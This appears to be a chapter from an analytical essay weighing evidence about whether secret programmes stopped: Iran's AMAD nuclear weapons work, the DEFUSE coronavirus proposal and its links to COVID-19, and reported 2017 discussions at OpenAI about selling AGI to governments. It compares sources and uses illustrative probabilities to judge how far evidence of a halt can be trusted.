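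Russia also makes accusations. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of its Security Council, said that the United States and its allies were violating the treaty through more than 300 laboratories around the world. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) noted that he offered no documented proof. Because the treaty has no inspectors, neither government can easily clear itself, and both can keep repeating their accusations with little consequence.

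In October 2026 the United States warned Russia that it was failing to meet its international health obligations by withholding details of the death of a worker from a plague research centre in Siberia, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026). The complaint concerns the risk of an infectious disease spreading, not weapons. But if Russia let foreign doctors examine the worker's medical records and samples, the doctors could check Russia's account without entering the laboratory.

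## Iran's halted weapons work of 2003

Western governments never obtained clear evidence that the Soviet biological programme had ended, but American intelligence agencies were surer about Iran. In November 2007 they judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, though they were less confident that it had not restarted the work. Iran says it never had such a programme.

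### The AMAD Plan and what stopped

Iran's nuclear work had two parts, enrichment and weaponisation. Enrichment, usually done in centrifuges, raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Most power stations need uranium enriched to a few per cent, and bombs need about 90 per cent. The same machines can produce both, so a country can enrich openly and call the work civilian. Weaponisation turns enriched uranium into a usable bomb. It requires explosives that squeeze a uranium core evenly, detonators that fire within a millionth of a second of one another, and a warhead that fits on a missile.

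Mohsen Fakhrizadeh led Iran's organised weaponisation work of the early 2000s, which was called the AMAD Plan. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) sets out what the agency had learned about the plan, much of it from member states. According to this information, the managers halted the plan in late 2003 and made a full record of the work. They also cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces to leave little evidence of what had been done there. If so, inspectors who came later could not have told from these sites alone whether the work had ended or moved elsewhere.

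In October 2003 Iran also promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment, after a dissident group had revealed an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. Iran ended this public suspension in January 2006. Nobody announced the separate halt to secret weapons work, and American analysts believed that halt was still in force when Iran restarted its centrifuges.

### The estimate of 2007

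The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the American agencies, had a nearly final draft on Iran by June 2007. It repeated the Council's 2005 conclusion that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, describes how the analysts reopened the draft when new information arrived and checked repeatedly whether Iran had planted the information. They also wrote an annex on other ways to interpret it, a sensible precaution after their mistakes about Iraq.

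The published summary, the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), gave a separate confidence level for each judgment.

| Judgment | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Until autumn 2003, military bodies were working to develop nuclear weapons under government direction | High |
| Iran halted the programme that autumn, and the halt lasted at least several years | High |
| The halt covered the entire programme | Moderate, according to the Department of Energy and the Council |
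| Iran had not restarted the programme by mid-2007 | Moderate |
| Iran was at least keeping open the option of developing weapons | Moderate to high |
| Iran intended, in 2007, to develop weapons | The analysts did not know |

The third judgment is about whether Iran had stopped all its weapons work. The analysts had good evidence that Iran had stopped certain activities, but the Department of Energy and the Council thought there might be others missing from the intelligence. The fourth judgment was weaker than the second because good evidence of a decision in 2003 is only indirect evidence of what people did in 2006.

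A footnote in the 2007 US National Intelligence Estimate defined Iran's "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design, weaponisation, and secret uranium conversion and enrichment. The definition excluded Iran's declared enrichment, which was the main target of UN sanctions. The analysts had written for officials who already knew the difference, as the intelligence agencies' chiefs did not intend to publish the estimate and confirmed that decision on 27 November. President Bush overruled them within days because he expected a leak, and the government released a summary on 3 December.

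Most readers remembered only the first clause, that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program". Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the estimate a great victory, and Bush later complained that other governments had lost interest in new sanctions. The analysts had hardly changed their forecast of when Iran could make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, which was still probably between 2010 and 2015. As Treverton points out, the summary omitted that the supply of this material would determine how soon Iran could have a weapon.

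Some critics reasonably asked how long the agencies would need to notice that the programme had resumed, given that they had needed four years to notice that it had stopped. According to Treverton, the Council was not sure it would find out quickly. Intelligence chiefs nevertheless repeated the main findings until early 2012. One of them, General Ronald Burgess, said in 2010 that his colleagues had seen no sign of a decision to go ahead, but added that "we don't know what we don't know".

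### The inspectors' assessment of 2015

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment in a deal with six other countries, and agreed to help the IAEA resolve its remaining questions about weapons work by the end of the year. The agency examined twelve areas of activity, from detonators to missile warheads. It concluded that Iran had carried out a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and some uncoordinated activities afterwards. It found no credible indications of weapons-related work after 2009, and judged that none of the work had gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain skills.

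The best evidence of activity after the halt concerned computer models of a nuclear explosive device. The agency assessed that Iran had run such models both before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, though the calculations were incomplete and fragmented. The Council's definition of the programme included weapon design, so this finding is hard to reconcile with a complete halt. It could still fit the judgment that Iran had not restarted the programme by mid-2007 if a few people running calculations do not count as a programme, but the Council never said how much work would count as a restart.

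The finding about the years after 2009 rests on an absence of evidence, and Iran had made evidence harder to find. Satellite images and other information indicated that Iran had installed a large cylinder, apparently a chamber for testing explosives, at the Parchin military complex in 2000. In February 2012 the IAEA asked to visit. Over the next three years Iran rebuilt parts of the building around the cylinder, demolished five nearby structures and scraped away soil. When the agency's director general entered the building in September 2015, the cylinder was gone. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but samples contained no trace of these chemicals. They did contain two particles of processed uranium, too few to prove anything. The agency wrote that Iran's alterations had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened.

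Iran may also have known some of the IAEA's plans in advance, which could have made evidence harder to find. Israeli officials later said Iran had penetrated the agency and sometimes knew beforehand which questions inspectors would ask and which sites they wanted to see.

*IAEA Releases Report on PMD in Iran's Nuclear Program*, by the Iranian news agency Tasnim, opened by reporting that inspectors had no credible indications of suspicious work. The IAEA had said this only about weapons work after 2009.

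### What the archive added

Early in 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took about 55,000 pages and 55,000 computer files from an archive on the weapons programme. Israel estimates that this was a fifth of the archive. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu revealed the theft on 30 April. The next day the IAEA (2018) restated its 2015 assessment.

Six Harvard researchers went to Israel in January 2019 to see samples from the archive. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) reports that Israeli officials chose what to show them, that none of the six read Farsi, and that none was an expert in authenticating documents. They could not say whether the rest of the archive contained anything in Iran's favour. They still found the case for authenticity convincing, because the documents were so detailed and agreed so well with public records. Such agreement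 is weaker evidence than it seems, since a competent forger would have read those records too. The IAEA, the United States, Britain and France received full copies and could compare them with secret information that a forger would not have had.

If the documents are genuine, the programme had reached a later stage than the IAEA thought. Senior officials had approved and budgeted for five ten-kiloton weapons and an underground test. By late 2003 engineers had settled on a design and were preparing to manufacture it. They had dug a tunnel at Parchin where they meant to cast and machine uranium parts. American and Israeli intelligence knew about the tunnel but had not realised it was for nuclear work. The engineers had practised with tungsten, apparently to avoid contaminating buildings with uranium that inspectors could detect. They lacked the uranium itself because Iran had hardly any centrifuges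 running.

Arnold and colleagues conclude that the IAEA was wrong to say the work had not advanced beyond feasibility studies. Their correction strengthens the judgment that Iran had a weapons programme to halt. It also shows that foreign agencies could miss a large part of such a programme while watching the country closely, so the fact that they saw no restart is weaker evidence against one than they may have believed.

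### Ended, dispersed or kept for later

The archive also describes how the halt was carried out, and analysts disagree about what to call it. Albright, Heinonen and Stricker, in *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program*, read the documents as showing that Iran decided in mid-2003 to decentralise and disperse the work. The Harvard group describes a stop order that closed large, identifiable facilities, after which the programme's leaders agreed in a series of meetings to keep filling technical gaps. They would do some of this research openly under civilian explanations, and the rest in secret because no civilian explanation would have been believable.

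These records contradict the IAEA's view that the later work was uncoordinated, at least for the first few years, but they do not show that the work continued for long. The documents largely stop after 2006, possibly because the work ended, because later papers were filed elsewhere, or because those papers were in the four-fifths of the archive that the Israelis left behind.

Two facts suggest that Iran wanted to be able to resume. Israeli officials told the Harvard group that Iran had gathered and indexed the papers in 2015 and 2016, long after the halt, and hidden them in containers that could be driven away at once. South Africa, by contrast, destroyed its weapon designs before announcing that it had disarmed. The Israeli officials also estimated that about 70 per cent of AMAD's staff had moved to a defence research organisation under Fakhrizadeh. But Iranian officials who had to answer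 the IAEA's questions also needed to know what their predecessors had done, and some of the binders held correspondence with the agency. A defence ministry that had given up the bomb for good would also have found other jobs for its scientists.

The evidence fits a suspension better than an abandonment. Iran stopped the expensive and conspicuous work in 2003, continued some research for a few years and kept the means to start again. Albright, Heinonen and colleagues go further, saying the archive contains a detailed plan to retain the weapons programme after AMAD. A plan made in 2003 is good evidence of what the planners wanted then, but it cannot show whether anyone was still following it ten years later.

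### A halt that Iran denies

In August 2015 Iran told the IAEA that it had had no coordinated weapons programme and that there had been no AMAD Plan, although it confirmed much of the agency's information about the organisations involved. It gave innocent explanations for individual activities, saying, for example, that it had developed fast detonators to prevent accidents with conventional explosives. The five accidents it first cited were unrelated to the detonator work and did not match the dates of that work. Iran later listed six more, at least one of which did not seem to involve a detonator. The agency did acknowledge that such detonators have growing civilian and military uses.

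Iran also called the archive a fake. Its UN mission said it was absurd to think Iran would leave sensitive papers in "some random warehouse".

This denial makes a restart harder to rule out. South Africa identified the people who had worked on its bombs and showed inspectors where the parts had gone. Inspectors cannot ask Iran where AMAD's engineers work now or where the machines meant for the Parchin tunnel are, because Iran says neither the engineers nor the machines existed. A government that had ended its programme but denied ever having one could not offer the evidence most likely to clear it.

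### Uranium at places Iran had not declared

The Israeli officials had told the Harvard group that the archive pointed to undeclared uranium in Iran. Outsiders could test this claim physically, unlike most of the officials' other claims. The IAEA (2025) reports that inspectors took samples at three undeclared locations in 2019 and 2020 and found particles of processed uranium at all three. Iran had already thoroughly cleared a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian.

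In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that three of the four places had been part of an "undeclared structured nuclear program" until the early 2000s, according to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025). Iran had used the fourth, a warehouse at Turquzabad, to store nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from that programme between 2009 and 2018. The early-2000s end date supports the claim that Iran halted the work. But the storage also shows how much inspectors could overlook, because the warehouse was in use when the IAEA issued its final assessment in 2015, and the assessment does not mention it.

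Iran replied that its security services had found further clues that sabotage had contaminated the sites. Israeli agents had entered one secret warehouse, so they might have entered another. But satellite images show that Iran removed a large amount of material from Turquzabad in the months before inspectors arrived, which sabotage would not explain. Iran's atomic energy organisation took the report as confirmation that its programme was peaceful, according to Press TV's *Iran says latest IAEA report attests to peaceful nature* (2025).

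### The loss of access

Inspectors had been losing the ability to monitor parts of the programme for years. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that had let them visit undeclared places. Iran also removed monitoring equipment, and by May 2025 the IAEA had lost its unbroken record of what exists and where, which it calls continuity of knowledge, for matters including centrifuge production (IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025)).

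On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The agency had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of the month. According to what the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) said was the text of a later IAEA report, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation in July, agreed on new inspection procedures in September, and cancelled that agreement in November. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and its first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who also held that post when the weapons work halted in 2003.

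Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026 but no other site. In a report of 13 November, the IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had not diverted declared nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In the agency's last estimate, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent on 13 June 2025. At 60 per cent, the stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly ten times what the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. Inspectors also do not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day.

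In October 2026, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). That is useful evidence about large buildings that satellites can photograph, but not about a design team in an office. FDD, a Washington institute hostile to the Iranian government, refers in *What Steps Must Iran Take to Construct Nuclear Weapons?* to reports in 2024 that American and Israeli intelligence had observed potential weaponisation work. Those reports predate the strikes, and FDD does not say what the agencies saw.

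Iran says it will not admit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war has permanently ended and its other conditions are met. This refusal is only weak evidence that weapons work has restarted, because a country that has just been bombed has reasons for secrecy even if it is hiding no such work. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly says that an inability to verify is not proof of diversion.

### Why only one of the claims weakens with time

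The claim that Iran halted its weapons work in autumn 2003 is about a fixed period, so its probability changes only with new evidence, such as the archive, which showed that the halt was partial. The same is true of the Council's judgment that Iran had not restarted by mid-2007. But the claim that Iran has still not restarted covers a longer period every day, and evidence collected in 2007 or 2015 does not directly show whether Iran restarted later.

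If a programme has definitely stopped but has a 5 per cent chance of restarting each year, then without monitoring the probability that it has restarted is 5 per cent after one year, 23 per cent after five and 40 per cent after ten. If monitors have a 60 per cent chance each year of detecting a restarted programme and find nothing for ten years, the probability is only about 3.5 per cent. It stays at that level because each further year without a detection lowers the probability as much as the chance of a restart raises it. If the monitors' annual chance of detection is 10 per cent, the probability after ten years of finding nothing is about 27 per cent.

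If the better monitors leave after those ten years, the probability rises from 3.5 per cent to about 11 per cent in 18 months and 25 per cent in five years, even if nothing suspicious happens. The probability that the programme stopped in the first place does not change.

The rate depends heavily on the chance of a restart, which inspectors cannot measure. If that chance were 20 per cent a year instead of 5, the probability after those 18 months would be about 31 per cent. The Council thought Iran had halted the work mainly because of international scrutiny, while Henry Kissinger suggested that the American invasion of Iraq had frightened its leaders. On either view, Iran was responding to circumstances that have since changed. Being attacked twice may have convinced its new leaders that they need a bomb, or that they could not build one without being attacked again. The strikes also destroyed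 equipment they would need to build one.

Losing inspectors matters most for uranium, which they were there to count. They were never likely to find weapon design work, which needs few people and little space, so outsiders have depended mainly on intelligence agencies to detect it. But as long as inspectors could account for the uranium, a secret design team had none to put in a bomb. When Iran halted weaponisation in 2003, it was years from a weapon because it had almost no enriched uranium. By June 2025 it had a large stock, so the same research would have been much more dangerous.

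If inspectors returned, they could recover some of the information they have missed. They could measure the remaining uranium and compare it with the 440.9 kilograms recorded before the strikes. They could also test suspect buildings for uranium particles, which they found in 2020 at two of the programme's former sites, Varamin and Marivan, more than fifteen years after it halted. Those methods would do little to reveal whether a few physicists had spent 2026 running calculations or testing tungsten parts.

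## The DEFUSE research proposal of 2018

In 2018 a group of scientists asked DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, for $14.2 million to study bat coronaviruses and alter some of them. DARPA rejected the proposal, called DEFUSE. One of the partners was the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the Chinese city where doctors reported the first known cases of COVID-19 in December 2019. The scientists say the project never got past the proposal stage. Experiments on viruses need few people and little space, and some critics suspect that one of the partners did part of the laboratory work anyway. Some think this work produced SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19.

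The dispute mixes three questions: whether anyone funded DEFUSE, whether the partners did any of the work with other money, and whether that work had anything to do with the pandemic. Only the first has a clear answer.

### What the scientists proposed and why DARPA refused

EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, led the proposal. Its head, Peter Daszak, pitched the idea to DARPA on 30 January 2018, according to a letter from Senator Rand Paul published by the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2024). The partners at that stage included Wuhan and the laboratory of Ralph Baric, a coronavirus specialist at the University of North Carolina.

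The full proposal followed in March. The scientists wanted to find out which bat coronaviruses might infect people, American soldiers in particular, and to reduce the danger by vaccinating bats. They also planned to alter some viruses to learn what allowed them to enter human cells. Taiwan News reported that about $1.2 million of the money was meant for the Wuhan institute.

DARPA was concerned that the plan involved gain-of-function research, which can make a virus more infectious or more dangerous, and that it "could have put local communities at risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Daszak’s coronavirus grant was rejected by Pentagon over ‘gain of function’ concerns*. A summary of the decision, *Rejection of DEFUSE Project Proposal*, adds that DARPA found some components interesting and might have funded them if money became available and the scientists produced a risk management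 plan.

Daszak and his critics agree that DARPA did not fund the project. But DARPA did not order anyone to stop, and it had no authority over what a Chinese laboratory did with Chinese money. As with the Huston Plan, a refusal ends an activity only if the activity depended on permission or, in this case, on the grant.

### How the papers became public

In September 2021 DRASTIC, a network of researchers investigating the pandemic's origins, published the proposal, which it said an anonymous source had leaked. Hot Air's *DARPA said no to Wuhan scientists' plan to release enhanced viruses* (2021) reported that an unnamed former Trump administration official had told the Telegraph the papers were real. This is weak authentication, because both the leaker and the official are anonymous. Daszak's later statements are much stronger evidence, because he defended the proposal as something DARPA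 had turned down and did not call it a forgery.

The campaign group U.S. Right to Know later obtained drafts and notes through a freedom-of-information request, *Public* reported. These gave outsiders a second source for the proposal that did not depend on the leaker.

Drafts can reveal intentions that the final version leaves out, but they also contain ideas and people that the authors dropped. Paul's inquiry found that the January pitch listed Vincent Munster, of the US government's Rocky Mountain Laboratory, as a partner. The final version does not mention him, according to a passage from The Atlantic reproduced in Haslam's *10 Questions for Linfa Wang*. It is unclear how much he knew of the details. His name on the pitch is therefore weak evidence that he was involved in the project, and no evidence that he did any of the work.

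The public argument also no longer matches what the papers contain. Hot Air's headline described a plan to release enhanced viruses among bats. A World Health Organization advisory group points out in its *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) that the proposed bat vaccine was a synthetic protein, which could not multiply or spread.

### Whether the work went ahead with other money

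U.S. Right to Know's *American scientists misled Pentagon on research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology* quotes Daszak as saying, "The DARPA proposal was not funded. Therefore, the work was not done. Simple." He infers from the lack of DARPA funding that the work was not done, and doesn't report anything he saw in Wuhan. The inference holds only if the partners had no other way to pay for the work.

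Baric was more careful when congressional investigators asked him in 2024 whether anyone had carried out the research with other funding. He replied, "Certainly not by my group. I don't know what China did", according to Haslam, in *The Daszak files he hid from Congress*. His denial deserves some weight because he ran the laboratory and risked a charge of lying to Congress, but he also admitted that he cannot clear Wuhan. Senate investigators interviewed him again on 10 April 2026, and jessicar, in *The Ralph Baric Interview Release*, notes that he had trouble remembering names and how he came to join certain calls in early 2020. Such forgetting is ordinary, and a scientist who forgot who had invited him to a call would still be likely to remember whether his own laboratory had spent months on a project.

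U.S. Right to Know finds Daszak's answer insufficient for two reasons. The first is an email suggesting that he could continue research without funding when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, halted a separate grant. The second is a progress report on that grant for the year ending in May 2018, which the group says describes gain-of-function work on coronaviruses by EcoHealth and the Wuhan institute. The partners therefore already had money for related research when DARPA was considering DEFUSE. But the report covers a period that ended only two months after they submitted the proposal, so it cannot show what they did after DARPA refused it. The group itself says its documents suggest that nobody had funded the work of concern before the 2018 submission.

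Other records show how widely scientists shared these ideas. Truthdig's *NIH Files Reveal Broader Coronavirus Engineering Research Before COVID-19* describes several American-funded projects that proposed similar changes to bat viruses. *Before COVID, an NIH lab chief proposed making a SARS-like bat virus* (Kamb, 2026) reports that the head of an NIH laboratory suggested a related experiment in emails in October 2019, a year and a half after DEFUSE. These findings count against Daszak's argument, since other funders could have supported the idea after one rejected it. But they also make DEFUSE less incriminating, because a proposal of this kind hardly singles out Wuhan if many laboratories were writing them.

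### What a proposal and a refusal are worth

Laboratories apply for far more money than they receive and often change their plans once funded. They also propose what they think the funder wants. In July 2026, *Pentagon asked for research projects that could have caused COVID* (Etzel, 2026) reported that Baric had told Senate investigators that DARPA requested risky projects in 2018. If Baric is right, DEFUSE reflects DARPA's interests as well as the scientists', so it is weaker evidence of what the scientists would have done without DARPA.

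A funder's refusal is also weak evidence that none of the proposed work was done. Scientists commonly try out part of an idea before applying, to show that it will work, and they may submit a rejected idea to another funder or fit it into an existing grant. DEFUSE was a programme of several years with fieldwork, a bat vaccine and laboratories in several countries, and the partners are very unlikely to have carried out all of it without a large grant that would have left records at a funder. A single set of experiments would have cost a small fraction of $14.2 million. The refusal is therefore good evidence that nobody carried out the whole programme, but weak evidence about any one laboratory component, which is what the dispute concerns.

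Invented figures can illustrate how the proposal and its refusal combine as evidence. Suppose a laboratory has a 5 per cent chance of having done a certain kind of experiment. Suppose also that 60 per cent of laboratories that do such experiments write a proposal for them, compared with 20 per cent of laboratories that never do the experiments. Finding a proposal then raises the probability from 5 to about 14 per cent. Now suppose that funders refused the proposal in 50 per cent of cases where the laboratory did the work and 90 per cent of cases where it did not. Learning of the refusal lowers the probability to about 8 per cent, slightly above the original 5.

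No record made public so far shows the Wuhan institute carrying out the experiments that made DEFUSE notorious. This is weak evidence that they were never done, because outsiders have seen so few of the institute's records. The lack of a published paper is also weaker evidence than it would normally be. Scientists usually want credit for their work, but a laboratory that had done these experiments in 2019 would have had strong reasons not to publish them in 2020.

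### The records that could settle it

Laboratories keep detailed records for their own use, as South Africa's enrichment plant did. Several kinds of these records would be direct evidence of whether the Wuhan institute did the proposed work.

| Record at the Wuhan institute | What it could show | Whether anyone independent has seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory notebooks | Which experiments the staff did, and when | No. EcoHealth could not get copies in 2021 |
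| Sequence databases | Which viruses the institute had collected or made | No outside body has reported seeing the full collection |
| Purchase orders | Whether it bought the genetic material and supplies that the work required | No outside body has reported seeing them |
| Freezer inventories | Which viruses it kept, including any it never published | No. WHO's group called for a review of inventories, but China refused WHO's request for documents |

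One dated notebook entry could show that the work took place, but showing that it did not would require a complete series of notebooks, which investigators could compare with the freezers and the orders. In the invented example, if such a search had a 90 per cent chance of detecting the work and found nothing, the probability that the work took place would fall from 8 per cent to below 1 per cent.

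That chance has probably shrunk since 2020, because anyone with something to hide has had years to remove the evidence. The most useful records may now be copies outside the institute, such as suppliers' invoices, files at companies that read or made genetic sequences, and emails to foreign colleagues. An investigator could try to match each order to a declared experiment. The equipment itself would prove little, since legitimate coronavirus research uses the same machines. The visitors to Soviet laboratories could not overcome the same problem.

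WHO's experts did not carry out such a search. When an international team went to Wuhan in February 2021, institute staff assured it verbally that they followed proper safety procedures, and the team did not inspect the laboratories. Daszak was a member of that team, as Paul pointed out at a hearing in May 2026 (transcribed in Rev's *COVID-19 Whistleblower Hearing*). WHO later asked China for staff health records, safety audits and interviews with staff. China refused and proposed that investigators look at laboratories in other countries instead. Health records and audits would mainly have helped to show whether there had been an accident. WHO would still have needed the notebooks and inventories to learn whether anyone had done the DEFUSE experiments.

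China's refusal is only slight evidence of concealment, because a government with nothing to hide would probably also refuse if it resented the accusation. The United States also declined to give WHO the data behind its own intelligence assessments.

Congress can summon American scientists and obtain American files, but it cannot compel the Wuhan institute to produce anything. Its inquiry has increasingly examined how officials in Washington behaved. In May 2026 James Erdman, a CIA officer who had led an investigation for the director of national intelligence, testified that the CIA had withheld records from him and suppressed its analysts' conclusion that a laboratory leak was likely. Reason's *Whistleblower Tells Congress the CIA Illegally Spied on White House Officials* (2026) also reported him saying that officials were declassifying about 2,000 documents. In August senators voted to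 hold Anthony Fauci, the former head of the NIH institute for infectious diseases, in contempt of Congress, according to CBS News' *What Fauci has said about COVID origins and gain-of-function research*. The NIH had already referred Baric in April for a ban on federal contracts. None of these steps included a finding that anyone had carried out DEFUSE, though the declassified documents might contain information about Wuhan that outsiders have not seen.

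### Whether it had anything to do with COVID-19

Those who connect DEFUSE to the pandemic rely mainly on a feature of SARS-CoV-2 that helps it enter human cells and that its closest known relatives lack. DEFUSE included plans to introduce similar features into bat viruses, and some proponents of a laboratory origin call the proposal a blueprint. They are also suspicious because the pandemic began in a city where one of the partners worked.

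WHO's group replied that similar features occur naturally in other coronaviruses, and that this one could have arisen when related viruses exchanged genetic material in an animal. It found no scientific evidence that anyone had manipulated the virus in a laboratory, but said the biological data could not refute this. In a 2026 Nature comment quoted by Truthdig, members of the group called it "scientifically implausible" that SARS-CoV-2 came from the viral material named in DEFUSE, even if DARPA had approved the project.

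That is a strong argument against the proposal as written, but a weaker one against the suspicion that the institute applied the same ideas to a virus it had collected but never disclosed. The virus's nearest known relatives, found in bats in China and Laos, share about 96 or 97 per cent of its genetic sequence, which is too distant for either to be its direct source. The institute's freezer inventories and sequence databases might show whether it had a closer relative, but nobody has shown that it did.

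The evidence for a natural origin is independent of DEFUSE. Many of the earliest known patients had visited or lived near the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan. Samples from stalls there contained both the virus and genetic traces of wild animals that can catch it. Chinese scientists tested 43,850 samples of blood donated in Wuhan before the outbreak and found no antibodies to the virus, so it had probably not been spreading widely for long. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and the market may only have amplified an outbreak that started elsewhere. WHO's group judged a natural origin the best-supported explanation but said the question remained open. It could not confirm or exclude a laboratory accident because it lacked the records.

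In *COVID conspiracy theories are making it harder to prevent the next pandemic*, Holmes, Rambaut and colleagues (2025) are more confident of a natural origin. These four virologists helped write a widely cited 2020 paper that argued against a laboratory origin, so they have a published position to defend. In Rev's transcript of the May 2026 hearing, Paul says that some of the paper's authors had privately raised serious concerns about a laboratory origin on a call in February 2020. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory origin as established, which goes well beyond what most American intelligence agencies had concluded.

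In 2021 four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural exposure to an infected animal, with low confidence. The FBI favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and by 2023 the Department of Energy did too, with low confidence. The CIA and another agency were undecided. In January 2025 the CIA favoured a laboratory origin, also with low confidence. The 2023 assessment reported no direct evidence that an accident had occurred or that any Wuhan laboratory had the virus before the pandemic.

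The agencies that favour a laboratory origin do not necessarily blame DEFUSE. Almost all of them agreed in 2023 that the virus had not been genetically engineered. A researcher could have caught an unaltered virus while collecting samples from bats or handling them in Wuhan, which would be a laboratory-related origin unconnected to the proposed experiments. The partners could also have done some of those experiments on other viruses without affecting anyone outside the laboratory. Finding the direct ancestor of SARS-CoV-2 in a farmed animal would answer the third question, but researchers would still need the institute's notebooks to answer the second.

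## OpenAI's "countries plan" of 2017

The "countries plan" was an idea for raising money that people at OpenAI discussed in 2017. Outsiders know of it only through journalists, who relied on interviews and on records they have described but not released. Nobody has published a document setting out the plan, whereas the DEFUSE proposal is public.

In 2017 OpenAI, which now sells ChatGPT, was a non-profit laboratory with about 60 staff. It hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as a person. According to its critics, the plan was to sell AGI to governments, including those of China and Russia, before OpenAI had built it. Nobody claims that a sale took place. Accounts differ on who had the idea, how far it got and why it ended.

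### The published accounts

Al-Sibai's *Puppet Masters* reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told a podcast in 2024 that he had heard "from multiple people" that OpenAI's leaders had once planned a bidding war between the American, Chinese and Russian governments. Aschenbrenner did not work at OpenAI in 2017, so his account is secondhand.

Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal gave a fuller account in March 2026, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. In autumn 2017 an ethics and policy adviser told OpenAI's leaders that the lab could coordinate other AI companies and eventually help create an international regime for advanced AI. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's co-founders, saw this as a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Dario Amodei, the researcher who had hired the adviser, asked which governments he meant, Brockman said the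 nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to destabilise the world order. Amodei thought that selling AGI to Russia and China would be close to treason, and he considered quitting. He left at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, now OpenAI's main rival.

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a more damaging account in The New Yorker. They identified the adviser as Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, and reported that Brockman had responded to his presentation by proposing to play the world powers against one another. By their account, executives grew more enthusiastic about the plan and discussed it with at least one potential donor, and it was explained at a company meeting. OpenAI dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. The company called this version "ridiculous", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around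 an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*. It said that nobody had taken any such plan seriously and that at most "ideas were batted around at a high level" about encouraging cooperation between nations.

The Atlantic published another account in September 2026, which IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026) covered on the 30th. A summary by the Taiwanese news site udn, *AI技術險賣給中俄！OpenAI黑歷史曝光 阿莫戴出走催生Anthropic*, names Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, as a second author of the plan and gives a different reason why it ended.

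The last row of the table translates each account into the stages from idea to execution.

| | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | The Wall Street Journal, March 2026 | The New Yorker, April 2026 | The Atlantic, September 2026 | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it | OpenAI's leadership | Brockman | Brockman | Brockman and Sutskever | Nobody named |
| What it was | A bidding war between the United States, China and Russia | A sale to the Security Council's nuclear powers | A way to make rival powers pay, perhaps through a bidding war | An international consortium that turned into an auction | Ideas for cooperation between nations |
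| How far it got | Leaders had "laid out a plan" | People discussed it briefly | A company meeting and a talk with a potential donor | A fundraising plan that OpenAI never carried out | High-level discussion |
| Why it ended | No reason given | No reason given, though Amodei considered quitting | Employees talked of quitting | Microsoft made a large investment | No serious plan existed |
| Furthest stage | Proposal | Idea or proposal | Proposal, perhaps early preparation | Proposal | Idea |

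### A consortium, a sale or an auction

In the consortium version, governments would have shared the benefits of AGI and managed its risks together. A sale to all five nuclear powers on the Security Council would have raised money without putting any of them at a disadvantage to the others. An auction would have given the technology to the highest bidder.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, told The New Yorker that the aim was a "prisoner's dilemma" that made it dangerous for a country not to give OpenAI money. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, though all would be better off if nobody did. Every government might have preferred that none paid for AGI, but one that expected its rivals to pay would have been afraid to hold back, and one that expected them not to could have gained an advantage by paying. Governments would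 have felt this pressure whether OpenAI sold to one buyer or to all who paid, so Clark's description doesn't show that anyone had planned an auction.

The accounts may describe the same idea at different times. According to udn, The Atlantic reported that it began as a consortium and later became an auction. Witnesses could honestly remember either a scheme for cooperation or a bidding war, depending on whether they heard only the early version or came to the later meeting. They could also easily have merged a few weeks of argument in 2017 into one memory, as Dean did with several of his conversations with Nixon.

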